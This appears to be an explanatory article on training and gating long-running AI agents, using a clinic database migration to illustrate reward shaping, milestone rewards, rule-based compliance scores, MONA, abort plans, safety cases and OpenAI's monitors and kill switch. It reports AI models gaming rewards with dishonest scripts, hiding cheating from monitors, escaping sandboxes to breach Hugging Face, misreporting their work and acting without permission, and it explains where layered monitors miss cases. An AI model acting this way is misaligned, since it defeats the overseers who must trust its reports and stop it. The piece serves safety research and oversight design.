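| Unverified to Verified | +4.95 |
| Verified to Verified, by verifying again | −0.05 |
| Verified to Unverified, by writing | −5 |
| Verified to the end, by deleting | −5 |

The agent now earns extra points as soon as it verifies, but it gains nothing by cycling between writing and verifying. The trace *verify, delete* scores 8.9 with or without the extra points. The potential has to be zero wherever a run can end, because otherwise an agent could verify, stop, and keep the extra points.

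The guarantee has two limits. It preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, including any faults, so if that reward doesn't account for stale backups, the agent will still ignore them. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will find an optimal policy in the time available. The reward machine in the robot comparison used this kind of shaping, with potentials computed from the machine itself, and still failed almost every task.

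### Milestones for language agents

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies milestone rewards to language models. It builds on GRPO, a common training method in which a model attempts the same task several times. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how the final result compares with the others. An agent that takes nine correct actions and then fails is therefore taught to avoid all nine. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, 39% to 47% of attempts during training reached at least one milestone but failed the task, so they earned no reward.

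Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, divides each attempt at its milestones, which a program detects from events such as picking up an object. An action n steps before a milestone earns 0.95ⁿ of that milestone's reward. The method compares this with the average for attempts that reached the same milestone, and then adds GRPO's credit for the final result. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model:

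| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Milestones and final result (BEACON) | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Milestones only | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| BEACON with half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |

The advantage was greatest on ALFWorld's longest tasks, where BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time and GRPO 53.5%. Training on milestones alone was far worse on ALFWorld than ignoring them. Wang and colleagues explain that training this way can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. Milestones are a better guide to success on WebShop. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 91.4% to 23.4% is too large to dismiss.

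BEACON assigns credit on the assumption that, once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly affects what follows. Wang and colleagues accept that this is only approximate when stages share resources. For safety, it can be badly wrong. If the clinic's agent deletes the backup to make room for the copy, it still reaches the milestone "copy complete", and every step in that stage earns credit, including the deletion. To rule this out, the milestone would have to require that the backup still exists.

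### Rules that score, gate and train

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, reward the procedure itself. Developers write temporal-logic rules about an agent's tool calls and give each rule a weight. The agent's compliance score is then

1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

A program can use the same rules to score a finished trace, to check each call before it runs, and to compute a reward for training. Using one set of rules prevents the training objective from diverging from the rules that apply in deployment, but an omission in the rules then affects all three uses.

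Elkoussy and Perez first scored seven models on procedures that used simple arithmetic tools. The models often reached the correct answer without following the procedure correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Every model was weakest at following the order.

Next, they used the rules as a gate. When the software blocked a bad call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it, compliance rose for five of the seven models. When the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule, four of the models had their lowest scores because they lost the chance to recover. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without a gate, 0.87 with warnings, and 0.53 with forced endings.

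For training, they used 300 short examples and Qwen3-4B, another small model. Compliance made up half of the reward, with a quarter for the correct answer and a quarter for similarity to a model trace:

| Test | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new values | 0.56 → 0.85 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar procedures | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
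| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

The gains on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following a procedure. On the full benchmark, it also made 9.1 tool calls per task instead of 50.5. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the compliance score from the effects of the other two parts of the reward, and it covers one small model with artificial tools.

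A weighted average is also a risky reward for serious rules. If the clinic had eight rules of equal weight, an agent that broke only the rule about verified backups would score 0.875, the same as one that only forgot to revoke a credential. An agent can also satisfy some rules by doing nothing. In a separate test, Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from evidence they retrieved. More answers then passed the rule that every name must appear in a tool result, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which contain no names to check. The clinic could set the reward to zero or below when the agent breaks a hard rule, and use the weighted score only for runs that break none.

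### Rewarding one step at a time

All these methods let a reward late in the run strengthen actions taken much earlier. Agents learn to plan this way, but they can also learn to prepare a cheat. Suppose the clinic's agent writes the script that compares the databases on the second day, and on the fourth it earns 10 points if the script reports no differences. The agent loses 1 point for effort whichever script it writes. A script that compares every field reports no differences 80% of the time, so it scores 7 on average. A script that skips the difficult fields always reports no differences, so it scores 9. Training will favour the second script, even if nobody looking at either day alone would notice anything wrong.

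*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, calls this multi-step reward hacking. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains the agent to maximise, at each step, only

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. No later reward flows back to the step. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer.

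If the overseer values the honest script at 8 points and sees no use in skipping fields, the honest script scores 7 and the script that skips fields scores −1. The method has an advantage even if the overseer can't tell the scripts apart, because both then score 7 and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that cheats. Under ordinary training, the fourth day's reward would have taught the agent to prefer the cheating script.

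*MONA* compares its method with ordinary training on three kinds of task. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward depends on passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, which involves loan applications, a model can pass information between steps in a hidden form. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world pushes boxes under a camera and can earn undeserved rewards by blocking the camera's view. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so they are limited evidence about runs that last for days.

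MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. If writing the dishonest script were penalized half a point less and the overseer couldn't tell the difference, the agent would learn to write it. The paper argues that single-step cheating is easier to address, since the overseer has only one action to examine. How the clinic defines a step therefore matters. If a whole day's work is one step, the agent can still learn to prepare a cheat in the morning and benefit from it in the afternoon, but if every tool call is a step, the overseer must judge thousands of calls.

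This limits the agent to long-term strategies whose value the overseer recognises. An unusual copying order that saves a day would earn no approval if it looked pointless to the overseer. The ALFWorld result for milestones alone gives some idea of how much an agent's performance can suffer when the final outcome no longer affects how it learns earlier steps, though a milestone detector is a much cruder guide than a thoughtful overseer.

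To keep the protection, the overseer has to judge the script by what it does, before anyone knows what it will report. Basing approval on results, for example by approving whichever scripts led to successful migrations in the past, might recover the lost performance. But the fourth day's reward would then influence the second day's training, and the dishonest script would again have the better record.

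## Deciding when an agent may enter the next stage

Training can make a dishonest comparison script less likely, but on the fourth day the clinic still has to decide whether to trust the script it has. It should make that decision at a gate, a check the agent must pass before entering the next stage. The gate's designer has to choose what evidence to require, who judges it, how long a pass stays valid, and what happens if the agent fails.

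The evidence should come from the databases rather than from the agent's account of them, and missing evidence should count as a failure. For example, if the test machine crashes while restoring the backup, that should count as a failure even though the backup may be fine, because nobody has shown that it works.

Whoever decides whether an agent may enter the next stage should have no stake in the result. When OpenAI's July 2026 monitor paused a long session, the user decided whether to continue. Users can recognise a false alarm quickly, but they also want the work finished.

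A pass only means that the conditions were met when the check ran, so it needs to expire. A one-hour limit is simple, but if the database changes after ten minutes, the pass stays valid for another fifty minutes. The clinic can also end the pass as soon as the database's log records a change, which catches such changes if the log is complete.

The response to a failure depends on its cause. If the backup is stale, the agent can make and verify a new one. If 300 records are missing before the switch-over, the agent has to return to the copying stage. If records have changed and nobody knows why, the agent should stop until a person finds the cause.

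Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI set a new rule in August 2026. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. Pausing is also a suitable default at a gate when nobody can tell whether there is a fault, as long as waiting is safe at that stage.

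### Gates before irreversible steps

Every gate takes time, so the clinic can't put a thorough one before every action. Suppose 2% of migrations have a fault, and a one-hour check catches 90% of faults. Early in the copying, a missed fault might mean three hours of repeated work, so the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 3 hours, or about three minutes. Just before the deletion, a missed fault might mean 1,000 hours of reconstructing records from paper, so the same check saves an average of 18 hours.

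A gate just before an irreversible step also covers the most stages, because it can catch any earlier fault that is still visible. A gate on the first day can't catch the loss of the backup on the third. But by the time the agent reaches the later gate, it may have spent days building on a fault, so quick checks at earlier stages are still worthwhile.

### Plans that are safe to abandon

Keeping an agent out of the next stage helps only if the agent can stop at that point without doing harm. In *Abortable plans*, an article on the Arbital wiki, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a plan abortable if it can easily be switched to one with very low net impact on the world. In his example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and it starts building replicating nanomachines to do the job. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the nanomachines may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have designed them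 so that a single instruction at any time would make them all quietly destroy themselves.

The AI therefore has to prepare the abort before it needs one. What matters is the combined effect of the part of the plan already carried out and the abort that follows it. With a deviation measure d like those in research on side effects, the condition could be that, for every number of actions k,

d(state after k actions and then the abort; state if the agent had never started) ≤ a small limit

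This is the inaction baseline, which can lead an agent to undo its own work. The clinic wants the agent to do that in an abort.

| Point in the migration | What remains if the agent simply stops | What an abort requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A partial copy of the patient data and two live credentials | Emptying the new database and revoking the credentials |
| After the switch-over | Doctors working in the new database | Copying their new entries into the old database, then switching back |
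| During the deletion | An incomplete old database | Restoring the deleted records from the backup first |
| After the clinic discards the backup | Only the new database | No complete abort is possible |

The first row conflicts with the clinic's limit on change, which allows the agent to delete only the old records. The clinic could let the agent empty the new database during an abort, but it should withdraw that permission at the switch-over, because after that the new database holds the only records of some patients.

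The second row shows that a migration becomes harder to abandon even before the agent deletes anything. After the switch-over, new entries accumulate every hour, and somebody would have to copy them back to the old database once the manager had unlocked it. The switch-over therefore needs its own gate, though a less demanding one than the deletion needs.

The clinic should also rehearse aborting from each stage. It might find that the deletion runs as a single database job, which continues after the agent stops. If the job were split into batches of 100 records, with a valid pass required before each batch, the clinic could stop it at about a hundred points.

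### A gate for the deletion

The clinic's complete gate could look like this:

| Evidence | Judge | Valid until | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch-over, a comparison under the lock found every old record in the new database, identical in every field. The lock is still on. | Program | Someone lifts the lock | Stop and call the manager |
| Every patient number in the old database has its own record in the new one. | Program | The next batch | Stop and call the database administrator |
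| A backup made under the lock matched the old database when the program restored it after the switch-over. | Program | The backup changes | Repair: make and verify a new backup |
| The clinic's software uses the new database. | Program | The setting changes | Return to the switch-over |
| No expiry setting or scheduled job will merge or remove records in the new database or the backup. | Administrator, then program | The next batch | Stop until the administrator removes it |
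| The deletion will finish early enough for the agent to revoke its credentials by midnight. | Program | 8 p.m., for starting | Wait until morning |
| The manager has approved this deletion in the manager's own system. | Records manager | Midnight, or withdrawal | Wait for an answer |

The agent must not be able to edit the program. The program has to compare the records field by field before the switch-over, while doctors aren't yet changing the new ones. It also has to save the list of old patient numbers before the first batch is deleted, since the deletion gradually removes them from the old database.

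Until the agent passes the gate, its credential for the old database should permit only reading. Once it passes, the access system adds the right to delete one batch at a time. This enforces the gate no matter which command the agent uses.

The gate can't rule out a fault that arises afterwards. The clinic should therefore keep the backup for at least a month, in case the supplier switches its duplicate-removal job back on a week later.

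### Checks with the same blind spot

Adding a second check to a gate helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they miss exactly the same faults.

Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to both checks. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it misses 5 of the 95 visible faults in every 100. The share of all faults that both miss is

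0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)² ≈ 5.3%

Adding more checks of the same kind can't bring that figure below 5%:

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed if 5% of faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Even without invisible faults, checks can miss the same faults because some are harder to find. If each check misses 1% of the easy half and 19% of the hard half, it misses 10% overall, but two checks together miss about 1.8%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

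Testing each check separately can't reveal this problem. The clinic would have to run both on the same planted faults and count how many both miss. With 1,000 faults, it should expect about 10 shared misses if the checks are independent and about 53 if 5% of faults are invisible to both. However, people can plant only faults they have thought of, so the test probably underestimates the share of faults that are invisible to both checks.

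At the clinic, two programs that work from the list of records to be copied will both miss the eleven patients who registered after the list was made. Comparing the new database with reception's appointment book would be more useful than running either program again. Extra checks also add false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly block 2% of sound requests, together they block about 4%.

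### The cost of frequent approvals

The manager could approve every action individually, but at two minutes each, a run of 1,000 actions would take more than 33 hours to review. Spending five seconds on each would reduce that to less than an hour and a half, but five seconds isn't long enough to judge a backup.

The closest evidence on how people cope with such a workload comes from cybersecurity. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. It also reports that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. This evidence is indirect, because burnout doesn't measure how often people make mistakes and alerts differ from requests for approval. An alert suggests that something may be wrong, whereas most requests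 are routine, so people might read requests even less carefully.

The clinic can measure how often the manager approves faulty requests by occasionally including a request with a known fault, such as a stale backup, in a test system where approval does no harm. If the manager refuses all 20 such requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The test works best if the manager doesn't know which requests are planted.

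Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications for compliance. They point to Anthropic, which reduced the extra computation for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. For the clinic, software would approve routine copying, and the manager would decide only on the switch-over and the deletion.

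The manager should also see more than the agent's summary. If the manager chose five patients and looked them up, they would immediately notice if the copy had lost everyone's allergy data. But if only 1% of records are damaged, five random lookups have about a 5% chance of finding one, so the program's check is still needed.

### Safety cases

A gate tests whether certain conditions are true, and a safety case gives the reasons those conditions are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing and deploying the most capable models. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so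 the argument need not show that the risk is zero.

For the deletion, a very short safety case might contain:

- **Claim:** the chance that the deletion loses a record for good is at most 1 in 10,000.
- **Argument:** this can happen only if the new database loses the record and the backup can't supply it. Each has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.
- **Evidence:** the comparison, the restored backup, and failure rates from similar systems.
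- **Assumption:** the two failures are independent.

A reviewer can challenge the assumption if it is written down. If the new database and the backup are in the same building, a fire could destroy both. If such a shared failure has a 1-in-1,000 chance, and each copy still has a 1-in-100 chance of failing overall, the chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000. That would make the claim false, even though every item in the gate's table might be true. The clinic could move the backup elsewhere before the agent deletes anything.

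A safety case for an AI model is much harder to write. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of such cases and noted that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Setting that bound requires failure rates for events that developers hope never to observe, so much of the case has to rest on indirect evidence.

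### Gates on a model

The clinic's gate controls what one agent may do next in one job. AI developers also use gates to control whether a model may continue training or enter wider use.

| | Gate within a run | Gate on a model |
|---|---|---|
| What passes | One agent, for one step | A model, for many future runs |
| Typical evidence | The present state of the databases | Behaviour across many tests, and attacks on the safeguards |
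| When a pass should lapse | The databases change | The model, its safeguards or its access change |
| What failure leads to | Repair, return or stop | More training, tighter limits or no release |

Neither gate can replace the other, because a model that has passed every review can still encounter a stale backup, and passing the clinic's gate doesn't show how the model will behave in another company's systems.

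OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning one that trains the most capable models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

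The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should measure whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking. This measurement matters for any gate because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested. Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and have a monitor that can alert a person on call and pause the run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

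OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each advance. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment (how far it acts as its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary, adds that employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

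This order makes sense, but at each review, the reviewers have to predict how a model will behave with access it hasn't had before. Good behaviour without the internet is only weak evidence of good behaviour with it. The internal stage helps because employees can observe the model with more access before customers depend on it, which is how OpenAI found that its long-running model would work around its sandbox.

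Developers do sometimes stop a model at a gate, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. At the clinic, an agent with these faults might report a backup that it never made. Thezvi judged that the training guidelines, if fully implemented, would be far ahead of present practice, but was unsure whether they would be enough.

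OpenAI judges its own models under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The November account says only that the group "may" review determinations.

Other developers had similar arrangements in 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, reaching an alert threshold led to a response plan that internal councils reviewed and approved. A developer that has to make an affirmative case can't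 advance a model without the evidence, whereas under an alert threshold, a danger that the tests miss triggers no response. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so this compares the two designs rather than the companies' current rules.

Outside assessors may make the evidence more independent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in late 2026. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

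### Monitoring between gates

A passed review can become out of date while a model is working, so OpenAI also monitors models between reviews. According to NDTV Profit, the system the company described in October 2026 starts with lightweight automatic screening, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and, for sensitive work, a comparison with network logs and other outside evidence. Serious alerts go to people, and some can pause the work automatically.

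Layers in sequence save computation and filter out false alarms, but each can dismiss a real problem. If three layers each forwarded 90% of real cases, independently of one another, only 73% would reach a person. Three independent checks at a gate, each catching 90% of real cases and able to stop the agent on its own, would catch 99.9%. OpenAI partly compensates by sending a random 5% of the activity that the initial screening clears for further review. This recovers only about one in twenty of the cases that the screening missed, but it lets the company estimate how many there were.

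OpenAI tested its monitoring system by replaying the behaviour recorded in July 2026, when its agents left their sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation and that the monitors weren't active during the evaluations where the real incident began. OpenAI also strengthened the system after learning how the incident had unfolded, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch a different kind of escape.

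A real incident in September is better evidence, though it also comes from OpenAI. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

Using a monitor in training can make the monitor less reliable as evidence. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting faulty rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. To avoid teaching a model to hide from the monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged when the monitor flags a training example. But the model can then keep a reward it earned by cheating, unless the program that grades the task detects the cheating.

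Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, connects the gates to individual jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, software checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. After a job is ordered to stop, the model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds.

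CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect the problem and decide what to do. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of stops caused by false alarms. If the clinic's monitor were as fast as the one in the September case, nearly 19 minutes could pass before the agent stopped, even if the reviewer decided immediately. In that time, a three-hour deletion of the clinic's 10,000 records would remove more than 1,000 of them.

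Stopping the model may not stop the deletion either. CIOL reports that a research process can keep running after Control Room cuts it off from the model, much like the nanomachines in Yudkowsky's example. A deletion job the clinic's database had already accepted could likewise continue, unless it needed a valid pass before each batch.
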